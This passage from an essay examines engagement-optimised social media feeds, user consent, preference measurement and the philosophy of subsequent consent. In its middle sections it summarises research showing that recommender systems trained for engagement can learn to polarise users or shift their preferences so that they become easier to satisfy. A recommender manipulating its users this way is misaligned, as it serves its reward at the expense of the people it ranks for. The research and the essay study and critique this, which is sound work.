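Young adults' news preferences show a similar gap. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave Americans aged 19 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight posts and react instinctively. Participants then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much they wanted similar posts in their ideal news feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources but engaged with them no more than with posts from unreliable ones.

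The study is better evidence of how people think about the gap than of how common it is. Its final sample was twenty people, after the researchers excluded four others who showed no gap. The design also encouraged different answers in the two tasks, because participants were asked to respond quickly and instinctively in one and to consider their ideal in the other. One participant described liking a single conspiracy post and then getting many more, which was not what they had intended.

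In interviews, the same twenty people arranged posts for an imaginary user, such as a 24-year-old activist. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than random feeds did. Eleven of them named accuracy or trustworthiness as a value that should guide the feed, and only five named entertainment. But people may choose worthier posts for someone else than they would for themselves. Four participants built feeds much like the engagement ranking, one of them because the task seemed to be to keep people on the site.

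### The case for trusting what people do

Economists have usually trusted behaviour over surveys, for good reasons. Survey respondents lose nothing by answering inaccurately, their answers may not predict what they will do, and they often say what they think the researcher hopes to hear. Someone who says in a survey that he wants long reports on pension reform, then spends the evening watching dog videos, may have been wrong about himself when he answered. The videos could be just what he wants after a day's work, even if he wouldn't list them among his values.

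The preference for system 2 is also open to challenge, because Kleinberg and colleagues assume, rather than show, that its wishes are the user's real ones. Plans can come from guilt, or from a wish to be more impressive. Someone who decides on Sunday to read history every evening may have a better idea by Thursday of what they need when they are tired. So even if Kerry would later disown an evening on the feed, it may still have done her good.

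During the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithmic feeds to chronological ones (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active on them. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, although on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Over three months, the researchers detected no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

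Both apps have changed a lot since then, and three months is a short time to change anyone's politics. The experiment does show that a chronological feed isn't necessarily more wholesome. Users spent less time on the apps with the chronological feed, and Fortune (2023) reported that they spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites. This may mean that they had lost something they liked and looked for it elsewhere, as a defender of ranking would say. It doesn't prove that they were glad to use the ranked feed, since a smoker who can't get his usual brand may buy another even if he wishes he didn't smoke. Fortune quoted David Lazer, one of the researchers, as saying that ranking makes it easier for people to follow their inclinations. Both sides could accept that, because people can be inclined to do things they would rather not do.

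The same disagreement recurred in 2026, when the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, published an essay by Ruby Thelot, a professor at New York University. 404 Media responded in *A16z Says You Actually Love Social Media, Enshittification Isn't Real* ("enshittification" is the writer Cory Doctorow's word for platforms getting worse once they have locked users in). Thelot had cited growing use and a customer survey in which social media scored 75 out of 100 for satisfaction. 404 Media replied that the survey had asked about things like loading speed and ease of navigation, and cited a poll in which 52% of Americans said they spent too much time on social media. People can think an app works well and also that they use it too much, so these findings don't conflict.

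404 Media also objected that many people stay on platforms because their school, employer or friends are there. This is a good reason not to assume that people like a platform because they use it. The objection matters less for the choice of feed, because someone who needs the platform can use it with either feed.

*Digital Addiction* also measures behaviour, so distrust of surveys isn't enough reason to dismiss its evidence. People set limits that locked their apps and gave up money to keep those limits, and anyone who thinks that behaviour reveals preferences has to count these choices too. But the evidence also supports defenders of engaging feeds. People who could set whatever limits they liked still kept about five-sixths of their use, and even on the higher estimate, more than two-thirds of use would remain if people had perfect self-control. Most of the time people spend on these apps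 is probably time they want to spend there, but the rest is substantial, and a minority of users account for much of it.

### One considered yes and many quick ones

Kerry had time to think when she pressed the button for the recommended feed. At half past midnight, the next video starts and she watches it. In the two-system model, she doesn't decide to do this, because system 1 keeps her watching before she considers leaving. It would be odd to call watching each video a fresh act of consent. If she consented to the videos at all, she did so when she chose the feed.

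How far Kerry's choice of the feed covers her lost evenings depends on what she foresaw. If she knew that her planned forty minutes tend to become ninety and chose the feed anyway, she accepted the extra time. Experienced users seem to know roughly how long they will spend. Participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment who had neither limits nor payments underestimated their use over the following weeks by only about six minutes a day, or 4%, though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. A user like Kerry therefore can't easily claim that the lost evenings surprised her.

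But she may foresee the overrun without welcoming it. She had no option to get forty minutes of the feed and then a stop. Her yes shows that she preferred the feed with its overrun to the following feed, but she could still wish every night that she had gone to bed earlier. The platform can fairly say that she took the risk of spending an extra fifty minutes on the feed, but not that she wanted to.

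Kerry's initial consent is even weaker as permission for later changes to the feed. In the worked example, she might choose a feed whose sessions were worth 9 to her and still be using it after changes to the ranking had reduced their value to 1. The company would see her sessions getting longer, which would look like growing enthusiasm. Her continued use therefore can't count as renewed consent, because in this example she would keep using the feed until it had lost almost all its value to her.

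The feed she chose on reflection ranks posts largely by what she does on impulse. If she finishes a cancer video out of fear, for instance, the feed becomes more likely to show her another. Her opt-in permits the company to use these signals, but it doesn't make them evidence of what she wants on reflection. Whether months of this could change what she wants, even on reflection, is a separate question.

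### Limits, pauses and asking again

A time limit lets people decide in advance, when temptation is weaker, but it is hard to know how firm to make it. If Kerry can dismiss the limit with one tap, it will do little to stop her at midnight. If she can't lift it at all, she may be locked out when she needs to reach a friend and then abandon limits altogether. Allcott and colleagues discuss a compromise in which users can always extend the limit after a wait. Their experiment randomly assigned people to limits that they could extend at once, after two, five or twenty minutes, or not at all. If temptation fades quickly, even two minutes might be enough, though the analysis of these versions is still to come. Users can mostly dismiss Apple's and Google's built-in limits immediately.

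People also have to set the limits, and few do, although most phones and large platforms offer them. In the experiment 89% of participants used them, but the surveys had guided them through choosing limits that matched their own ideal, and the researchers expect that only offering the tool would have achieved less. They suggest that governments could require regular prompts to consider a limit, or a default limit that users can change. A 2019 US bill proposed a default of 30 minutes a day. Users would be at least as likely to abandon a default limit as a default feed, since platforms would have the same reasons to talk them out of it.

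Pauses are a milder measure. Kleinberg and colleagues model a pause as an item with little value and little moreishness, which gives system 2 a chance to take over. Suppose that one item in ten on Kerry's feed were a minute-long pause with no value and no pull, and that the pauses didn't change her interest in the videos. With p at 0.9, her average session would shrink from 14 items to about 10, and its value would rise from 1 to about 5. For someone whose feed had no moreishness, the same pauses would lower the value of a session only from 10 to about 9.4. Real people may learn to ignore pauses, so the benefit could be much smaller. The platform could also learn from pauses, since if many users left as soon as one appeared, that would suggest they had stayed until then because they were hooked.

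Asking people how much time they want to spend on the feed would do more about the overrun than asking them again which feed they want. If Kerry still prefers the recommended feed to the following feed, she will give the same answer every year and still be up at midnight. The platform could instead tell her that she spent eleven hours on the feed last week, ask how many she would like to spend next week, and turn her answer into a limit. It should ask in the daytime, before she starts scrolling, because an answer given mid-session would come from the state of mind that the question is meant to guard against. Someone content with eleven hours could choose to keep them.

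An arrangement like this would bring the time Kerry spends much closer to the time she wants to spend, but it wouldn't change which posts she sees. She could keep to her forty minutes every night and still spend them on the kind of angry political posts that participants in Milli and colleagues' study said they didn't want.

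## Can a feed create the preferences that later approve of it?

Suppose Kerry keeps to her forty minutes a night for two years. One afternoon a friend asks whether she is glad she chose the recommended feed, and after thinking about it she says yes. A defender of the feed could cite her answer as evidence, since she gave it on reflection and not while scrolling at midnight. But two years on the feed may have changed what she wants even when she stops to think. If so, her answer is partly a product of the feed she is judging.

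A critic of engagement-optimised feeds can put the argument in four steps:

1. Using a feed changes what people want, what they believe or which accounts they follow.
2. People who have changed in this way approve of the feed more than they otherwise would.
3. Their approval is therefore partly the feed's own product.
4. So their approval is weaker evidence that the feed suits them than it would be if the feed had left them as they were.

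We can call a preference induced if the system being assessed produced it. To show that Kerry's approval is induced, a critic needs evidence that feeds change people and that the changes favour the feed, because some changes count against it. Someone who has clicked on a hundred misleading headlines, for example, may learn to distrust everything the feed recommends.

### Tastes, beliefs and follows

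Tastes are the most obvious thing a feed could change. Kerry used to watch twenty-minute films about restoring chairs. After a year of forty-second clips, the films may feel slow, and she may sincerely prefer the clips. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI systems affect people's preferences, gives a similar example of a recommender that optimises for immediate enjoyment and shows more and more short, fast, highly stimulating content.

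A change in Kerry's beliefs could raise her opinion of the feed even if her tastes stayed the same. She now thinks her city is dangerous, so she sees clips about local break-ins as useful warnings and would feel less safe without them. If the belief is false, she values the clips for a bad reason.

The feed can also change which accounts Kerry follows. When she follows an account she found through recommendations, its posts appear in her following feed too. After two years the two tabs may look so alike that she sees little reason to switch, even if her tastes and opinions haven't changed.

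Kerry could correct some of these changes more easily than others. She can check her belief about crime against police figures, and she can review the accounts she follows and remove some. She has nothing similar to check a taste against, since a sincere liking for short clips isn't a mistake.

### How a system could gain by changing its users

A company doesn't have to intend any of this. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, considered a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. The system can raise its score by improving its predictions or by making its audience easier to predict, which it might do by changing people's interests or driving some of them away. For instance, an outlet that publishes inflammatory material may lose its moderate readers, and this can raise the system's score.

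Seemingly harmless details of training can affect whether a system exploits this opportunity. In simulations, Krueger and colleagues added an outer layer of training that repeatedly copied the best-performing versions of a recommender. Users' interests then drifted earlier, faster and further, although the training target stayed the same.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a political content recommender trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. The reward was user engagement. The recommender consistently learned to polarise its simulated users with early recommendations, because they then engaged more reliably with later ones that matched their new views. Kasirzadeh and Evans add that large platforms such as Facebook have begun to use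 reinforcement learning in their recommenders.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, modelled the process one step at a time. A user's next state of mind depends on her present one and on the posts she sees:

P(next state | present state, posts shown)

The posts a system shows today therefore affect how engaging tomorrow's posts will be. A system that maximises engagement over many steps can gain by moving users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues trained several recommenders on simulated users and scored each one twice, by the preferences users had at the time and by the preferences they had started with:

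| Recommender | Score by preferences at the time | Score by starting preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Looks many steps ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Looks many steps ahead, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The far-sighted recommender without a penalty performed best when judged by users' later preferences and worst when judged by their initial ones. A company that measured only current engagement would therefore choose it. The one-step recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less strongly.

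The simulation shows that this incentive can exist. It doesn't show how strong the incentive is on a real platform, because the researchers deliberately built a setting in which a recommender could gain by shifting preferences. Their simulated users drifted towards convenient preferences, some of which made them more predictable. Real users' preferences may be harder to shift, or may shift in ways that bring a platform no extra engagement.

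### Which version of the user should judge?

In later work, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asked what a well-meaning designer should aim for when a system can change its users' preferences. A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes, here according to how much a person values them. Designers usually treat it as fixed. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions and which the system's own actions can change. A recommender that maximises engagement over time is then roughly maximising

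R_θ₀(a₀) + R_θ₁(a₁) + R_θ₂(a₂) + …

where a₀ is the system's first action and θ₀ is the person's state of mind when it happens. Each action gets its score from the person as he is at that moment.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, showing him theories gives a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore do best by converting him, and afterwards he will be pleased with what it shows him.

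Before he believes in conspiracy theories, Bob would want the system never to show them to him, even if he came to believe them. Once he believes them, he would want it always to show them, even if he stopped believing. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, and Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous. Most people will side with Bob's original preferences, but the mathematics doesn't favour either set. If the system showed him piano lessons instead and the numbers stayed the same, it would seem to have helped him.

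Making the system less far-sighted would protect Bob, but it can cause other trouble. A system that considers only the next click will favour clickbait, which wins the click and costs the user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for what a system should aim at, and find a serious weakness in each. Five of the rules bear closely on feeds:

| Judge the system by | Main weakness |
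|---|---|
| The user's preferences at each moment | Rewards changing the user, as with Bob |
| The user's preferences at the end | Ignores every objection the user had along the way |
| The user's preferences at the start | Can prevent the user from ever changing her mind |
| The preferences she would have had without the system | Gives up on improving her preferences |
| All the preferences she could come to have | May allow the system to do nothing at all |

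If we ask Kerry after two years whether she is glad she chose the feed, we are using the second rule. Asking her on the day she pressed the button would be closer to the third, but she knew less then about what the feed offered.

*Constructive Alignment* tries to avoid picking one version of the user by proposing limits on how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences from the path they would have taken under some baseline. A feed of only the accounts a user follows is an obvious baseline for a recommender, but it would be a poor one if earlier recommendations had already filled it with new accounts. The limits also treat all large, fast changes alike, so they could restrain a feed that taught Kerry to love opera as much as one that made her afraid of her neighbours.

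All these models cover less of what users might do for themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a user who clicks less often whenever her opinion has moved too far from her original one. If the recommendations and her friends' opinions are far enough from that original opinion, her chance of clicking eventually falls to zero, and the recommendations stop affecting her directly. Some real users ration their clicks. But to use this strategy, a user must remember her original opinion and notice how far she has moved from it, and Kerry can't say when she changed her mind about Geelong.

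Not all models predict that feeds push opinions to extremes. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) reports simulations in which people who started out neutral became polarised fairly easily, but people who were already polarised did not become more so. Promoting viral content reduced polarisation. Results like these depend heavily on what the modeller assumes about how people respond to posts.

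### Two feeds, each preferred by its own users

A simple example shows why induced preferences would be a problem for anyone who ranks feeds by approval. Suppose a platform randomly gives 1,000 newcomers the recommended feed and another 1,000 the following feed. A year later, everyone spends a week on each feed and then rates both out of ten:

| | Rating of recommended feed | Rating of following feed |
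|---|---|---|
| Spent the year on the recommended feed | 8 | 5 |
| Spent the year on the following feed | 5 | 8 |

The company could truthfully report that people who use its recommended feed prefer it by three points. A rival that offered only a following feed could report the same about its own. Everyone in the example has tried both feeds and sincerely prefers the familiar one. Nobody is lazy, confused or misled by a button, so a better choice screen wouldn't help.

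To see what the ratings reveal, let d be the number of points by which the recommended feed is better for users regardless of what they are used to, and let h be the extra points that a feed gains from a year's use. Then

d + h = 3 for people used to the recommended feed

h − d = 3 for people used to the following feed

so h = 3 and d = 0. Familiarity explains all of the approval, and the ratings give no reason to rank either feed above the other.

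Real results would probably be less symmetrical. If people used to the recommended feed preferred it by 4 points, and people used to the following feed preferred theirs by only 1, the same calculation would give h = 2.5 and d = 1.5, so the recommended feed would seem better by 1.5 points. But this assumes that a year's use adds the same number of points to either feed, which a critic of engagement-optimised feeds would deny. If use adds 4 points to the recommended feed and 1 to the following feed, the same ratings are compatible with no difference in quality. If it adds 5 and 0, the following feed is better by a point. Ratings alone therefore can't distinguish a better feed from one that people come to like unusually well through use.

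Approval can still be informative when it goes against habit. If people who had spent a year on the recommended feed preferred the feed of accounts they follow, that would count heavily against the recommended one. Otherwise, ranking the feeds requires another standard, such as how well people sleep or whether their beliefs about crime are accurate.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The 2023 experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues came close to this design. The researchers randomly assigned its 4,965 participants to the algorithmic or the chronological feed, whichever they had used before, and paid them a small sum to stay on it. About seven weeks later they asked about politics. This let them measure the effect of turning the algorithm on, among people who had been using the chronological feed, separately from the effect of turning it off:

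| Result after about seven weeks | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities typical of Republicans (average share) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had no positive view of President Zelensky of Ukraine | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
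| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning the algorithm on moved these political attitudes roughly 5 to 7 percentage points in a conservative direction, while turning it off moved them by a point or less, which could easily be chance. The individual estimates are imprecise; the plausible range for the question about Trump is about 1 to 10 points. But an index combining all the questions on policy and current events also shifted significantly, so the result doesn't depend on a few selected answers.

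The researchers detected no effect in either direction on which party people identified with, on affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other), or on wellbeing.

The accounts people followed help explain why the effect went only one way. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear, and liberal posts about 3% more likely. People the researchers switched to the algorithm started following more conservative activists. When the researchers turned the algorithm off for existing users, those users kept following much the same accounts.

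Gauthier and colleagues also measured how these new follows changed the chronological feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed was 9 percentage points (60%) higher for people who had been switched to the algorithm than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed. Only 599 participants supplied data for this comparison, so the size of the increase is uncertain. But the result suggests that someone who tries recommendations for a couple of months and then switches back will find a different feed from the one she left.

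Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the evidence that its effects last comes from comparing different people. Those who switched to the algorithm ended up with attitudes similar to those of its long-standing users. We would expect this if the long-standing users had changed in the same way years earlier and stayed that way, but we might also see it if the two groups differed in other ways.

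Most people on the chronological feed had deliberately left X's default. They were slightly older than people on the default feed, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the results, but the researchers couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control. Perhaps people who care enough to change a setting also react more strongly when someone changes it back.

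This also limits what we can learn from the experiment about an opt-in law. A user who opts in switches from a following feed to recommendations, as did the group whose attitudes changed. But she switches because she wants to, whereas those participants had chosen the following feed and switched because researchers paid them.

The direction of the shift probably reflects X in 2023 more than ranking in general. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, suggested that the algorithm promoted engaging content, which in that setting happened to be more conservative. Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid added that nobody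 knows whether the effect lasts, grows or fades over a longer period.

### Smaller effects and missing ones

The Facebook and Instagram experiment during the 2020 election found no significant change in political attitudes, but it only turned the algorithm off. The X experiment also found no significant change when it turned the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that Facebook and Instagram users, too, may have kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm. That may be right, but the result would be the same if ranking on those apps had never affected anyone's politics. An experiment that turned the algorithm on for people who had never used it would distinguish the two explanations.

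In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did vary what people saw from the start. They ran four experiments with 8,883 Americans on an imitation of YouTube. In the first three, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. Either two or three of the four took the same side as the video they had just seen. In the fourth, the researchers assigned people a series of videos that either stayed at the same level of extremity or became steadily more extreme.

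The slanted recommendations raised the share of videos people chose from their own side by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives, but opinions barely changed. The two clearest exceptions, both in the third experiment, were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first three experiments were large enough to detect effects of about 0.02 to 0.04, so the researchers probably didn't miss a large effect.

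This is good evidence against a single session of slanted recommendations radicalising people, but weaker evidence about a feed that someone uses for years. The average session lasted 23 minutes, and going from two like-minded recommendations in four to three in four is a modest change. A single session also gives people no time to build up a new list of followed accounts, which seems to have mattered on X. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out long-term effects or effects on small groups of vulnerable users.

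Ranking can have larger effects when someone targets a particular kind of post. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 X users before the 2024 American election and used a browser extension to reorder their algorithmic feeds for a week. For some people, the extension pushed down posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and for others it added more of them. Compared with people whose feeds were left alone, the first group came to feel about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and the second group about 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate this to roughly three years of change in American polarisation. They took their final measurements the day after the experiment, so they couldn't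 tell how long the effect lasted.

The X experiment found no such effect on feelings towards the other party, although it lasted much longer. The two results are compatible, because Gauthier and colleagues compared X's two existing feeds, while Piccardi and colleagues changed the amount of one especially hostile kind of content. A ranking can evidently shift these feelings, even if X's own ranking did not in 2023.

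About three-quarters of participants in the re-ranking experiment noticed no effect on their experience of X, so people's feelings can shift without their realising that the feed has changed. This supports the critic, since a user can't allow for an influence she hasn't noticed. But the models by Krueger, Kasirzadeh, Carroll and their colleagues predict that a system will learn to change its users when doing so increases engagement. In this experiment, the changes that shifted people's feelings had no detectable effect on how long they spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts, although a larger study might have found a small effect.

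### Does the changed user approve of the feed?

The evidence for the first step of the critic's argument is reasonably good. On X, turning on the algorithm changed some political attitudes and led people to follow new accounts. Turning it off for existing users reversed neither effect. None of these experiments shows that a feed makes people approve of it. Gauthier and colleagues grouped their survey results into seven measures, none of which covers which feed people preferred at the end.

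The closest thing to approval in their results is use of X. People who had switched to the algorithm were 5 percentage points less likely to have cut down on X than those who stayed on the chronological feed. But people can use a feed more without approving of it more, as the evidence on self-control shows, and these users reported no gain in wellbeing. Someone who has become more conservative could plausibly come to approve more of a feed with more conservative posts, but it is just as plausible that she will like her chronological feed better, now that it contains posts from the same accounts.

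A fairly small addition to the X experiment would test this. After the seven weeks, the researchers would stop the payments, give everyone a week on each feed and then ask them to choose, with neither option selected in advance. If, for example, 70% of the people assigned to the algorithmic feed chose it, compared with 50% of those assigned to the chronological feed, the feeds themselves would have produced the 20-point difference in approval, because the assignment was random. If both groups chose it at the same rate, the critic's argument would fail at its second step, at least for X and over seven weeks.

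The researchers could also find out how the feeds had produced the difference. For the trial week, they could give half the participants a following feed built from the accounts those participants had followed before the experiment. If the difference disappeared in this group, the new accounts would be the cause, and a platform could largely undo it by letting users restore an old list. If the difference remained, the feed would have changed the participants' preferences. Changing a setting would then not restore Kerry's earlier preferences, and she might not want them back.

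## Does approval after the fact count as consent?

In her third year on the recommended feed, Kerry spends a month trying the feed of accounts she follows. It works properly and nobody nags her to leave it, but she switches back because she misses the furniture restorers and her cousins post less than she remembered. The platform can now point out that she has chosen its feed twice, the second time after using both.

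Her return is better permission for what the feed does from then on than her first yes, when she had only a rough idea of what she was agreeing to. She now knows how long she spends on it in the evenings and what a week of cancer videos does to her sleep. Similarly, few doctors would doubt the consent of a patient who asks for a second course of a treatment after going through its side effects.

The platform could also treat her return as late consent to the past two years, or as proof that the feed has been good for her. A critic will reply that those two years shaped the tastes she used to compare the feeds. X's algorithm changed some people's opinions and which accounts they followed, and people may come to prefer whichever feed they are used to.

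Defenders of the feed can answer that all preferences have causes. A person may like strong tea because her parents made it strong, but the preference is still hers. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, dismisses as a straw man the idea that deciding for oneself requires freedom from all influence. If having a cause disqualified a preference, the critic's own preference for chronological feeds would be disqualified too. The critic therefore has to explain what is wrong with the feed's influence in particular.

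### Can a later yes cover what has already happened?

Philosophers have discussed consent after the fact mostly in connection with paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good. In 1972 Gerald Dworkin suggested that parents who restrict a child are betting that the child will later see the wisdom of the restriction. Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, developed a general theory in which the actual consent of the person affected justifies the interference. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, listed Carter's options: the person agreed beforehand, she agrees afterwards, or she would agree afterwards if someone asked her or gave her a relevant piece of information.

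This theory was designed to defend parents and rescuers, and it fits a platform less well. Carter's paternalist acts mainly for the other person's welfare, whereas the platform ranks posts mainly to get responses it can use. The platform hardly needs the defence for most of Kerry's lost evenings, since her first consent already covered them. Later consent would matter for effects that her first consent didn't clearly cover, such as the cancer videos and her new fear of the city.

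Van De Veer found it "surpassingly mysterious" how later consent could waive a right that the person still had when the act took place. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, answers that the moral force of consent comes from an attitude of not minding. Someone who doesn't mind gives up her claim to compensation, and she can do that before or after the event.

Not minding is different from being glad. Chwang imagines a prankster who throws someone's bag into a river, unaware that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into the bag. The owner can be glad of the outcome and still ask the prankster to pay for the wet belongings. Conversely, when a graduate student cited a draft of Chwang's paper and asked permission afterwards, Chwang didn't mind, but had no wish for the draft to be cited.

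On this account, Kerry's return is weak evidence that she consents to what the feed showed her over the past two years. It shows that she prefers the recommended feed from now on, but she may still resent the cancer videos, just as a diner may go back to a good restaurant and still want a refund for the meal that made her ill. If she has never thought about whether she minds the videos, she hasn't consented to them either, because Chwang doesn't count having no attitude as not minding. To find out whether she consents, the platform would have to ask her.

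Suppose it does ask, and she says she doesn't mind. Sun (2025) argues in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?* that this answer comes too late to change what happened. In Sun's example, a patient agrees to an operation on his broken nose but refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting what patients will like, does the cosmetic work anyway, and the patient loves his new nose. Sun thinks the surgeon still wronged him, and would have done so even if he had woken up angry and stopped minding only years later.

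Sun limits the argument to high-stakes consent about one's body, which doesn't include consent to a feed, but part of the reasoning still applies. When a lender writes off a loan, that doesn't mean the loan never existed. Similarly, if Kerry decides not to hold the platform responsible, she gives up a complaint she was entitled to make. Chwang comes close to this view in wondering whether "forgiveness" might be the right word for the attitude. Kerry's later approval can therefore settle her complaint, but it doesn't show that the platform acted properly.

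A later verdict may matter more for what happens next than for what has already happened. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* gives the example of a man who is pulled back from an unsafe bridge. If he condemns the rescue, it was still justified, provided nobody knew he would object, but stopping him again would be wrong. Similarly, if Kerry says she did mind the cancer videos, the platform can no longer claim to believe she is happy to see more of them.

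### An approval that would have come anyway

If approval after the fact could justify an act, then an act that caused people to approve of it would justify itself. Chwang gives the example of a mad scientist who brainwashes passers-by into approving of what he does to them. Chwang agrees that their approval doesn't justify his actions, but points out that people can also be brainwashed into consenting in advance. The problem would therefore be the brainwashing, regardless of whether people agreed before or after the act.

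If someone held a view before being brainwashed, Chwang gives that earlier view more weight. Children raised in a cult may never have had an earlier view, so in their case we have to ask whether the causes of their approval bypassed their reasoning. Chwang admits to leaving this distinction "nebulous".

A feed rarely bypasses anyone's reasoning so completely. Kerry can think about each post, and she thought about her return. But her approval could be poor evidence without any brainwashing, if she would have given it to a bad feed as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we begin by thinking it equally likely that the two years were good or bad for her. If they were good, there is an 80% chance that she returns after her month away. If they were bad, she might still return out of habit, with probability b. Then

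probability that the feed was good for her, given that she returns = 0.8 / (0.8 + b)

If b is 20%, her return raises the probability from 50% to 80%. If b is 60%, the probability rises only to about 57%, and if b is 80%, it stays at 50%. The platform can't show that b is low by reporting how many people return. It would need to use a separate measure, such as sleep, to identify people whom the feed had made worse off, and then see what share of them came back.

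### Sour grapes and hidden causes

Elster's *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983) asks why satisfying people's wants should be the standard for social choice when those wants may have adjusted to what was possible. The title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Keeping the grapes from him would then seem to do him no harm, but only because he had already given up on them. The preface notes that if people's preferences adapted without limit, anything we did would satisfy them.

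The feed Kerry has turned against was always one tap away, so she is not in the fox's position. If two years of use produced her preference for recommendations, that preference is induced, not adaptive. Part of it could still be adaptive, though, because neither tab now offers a lively feed of family news. Her cousins post less than they used to, perhaps because they too now spend their time watching strangers. If Kerry says that she never much cared for family news, she may be doing what the fox did. We can't tell from her choice between the tabs, because neither offers the feed she has stopped wanting.

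Elster approves of one way of fitting wants to circumstances, "character planning", in which a person recognises her limits and deliberately shapes her wants to suit them. Colburn thinks Elster never explains clearly how this differs from what the fox does, and proposes that the difference is covert influence. An influence is covert if it would no longer explain the preference once the person knew about it. Colburn's example, taken from the philosopher Roger Crisp, is a cinema that flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film. People leave their seats believing they want ice cream for its taste. If they learned about the adverts, they would either find some other reason to want it or come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving.

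Colburn says that most preferences form without conscious thought, including everyday wants for food and sleep. So the fact that someone doesn't know where a preference came from isn't enough reason to discount it.

This test separates two of Kerry's preferences. If a friend tells her that she likes forty-second clips because she has watched thousands of them, she can accept that and go on liking them. But she values the clips about break-ins as warnings. If she came to value them because she once watched a few to the end and the feed then sent her hundreds, she can't accept that explanation and still value them as warnings, unless she has other evidence about crime.

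A preference can deserve respect even when it comes from adapting. A keen runner whose knees give out may come to love swimming, and if she looks back on the change and is content, nobody should tell her that she really wants to run. The philosopher Serene Khader defends a related view in a book about women living in poverty and oppression. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Khader denies that adaptive preferences are necessarily irrational, unconscious or a failure of autonomy. She objects to preferences that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that form in conditions bad for flourishing, and that people might be persuaded to change after scrutinising them in better conditions.

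A middle-aged woman who spends forty minutes a night on a feed is very different from those cases, and by this definition her liking for short clips need not concern anyone else. That might not be true of a user who sleeps four hours a night because of the feed. Khader's list of mistakes that outsiders make is more useful here, because both sides of the argument about feeds make them. One mistake is to treat a choice made from poor options as what the person wants all things considered, as a platform would if it took Kerry's return to mean that she wanted nothing better. Another is to overlook a trade-off that someone else has imposed, such as having to accept the crime clips to see the upholsterers. A third is to mistake an unfamiliar way of living for a deprived one, as critics who read long books might if they can't believe that anyone sincerely likes short videos.

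The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks Khader is wrong to reject the autonomy view. Telling people that their preferences aren't their own may be disrespectful, but that doesn't make the claim false.

### Wanting to want it

Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin connect autonomy with a person's attitude to her own desires. A smoker's desire for a cigarette is a first-order desire. If she also wishes she didn't want it, she has a second-order desire that conflicts with the first. For Frankfurt, a desire is fully hers when she identifies with it wholeheartedly. Dworkin puts more weight on her capacity to reflect on her desires and to accept or try to change them.

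Some people who return to the recommended feed would fail Frankfurt's test. A man might switch back after a month and dislike himself for it, like a smoker buying another packet. The platform would record the same tap for him as for Kerry, who passes the test because she thinks an evening with the restorers is well spent and is happy to be someone who enjoys it.

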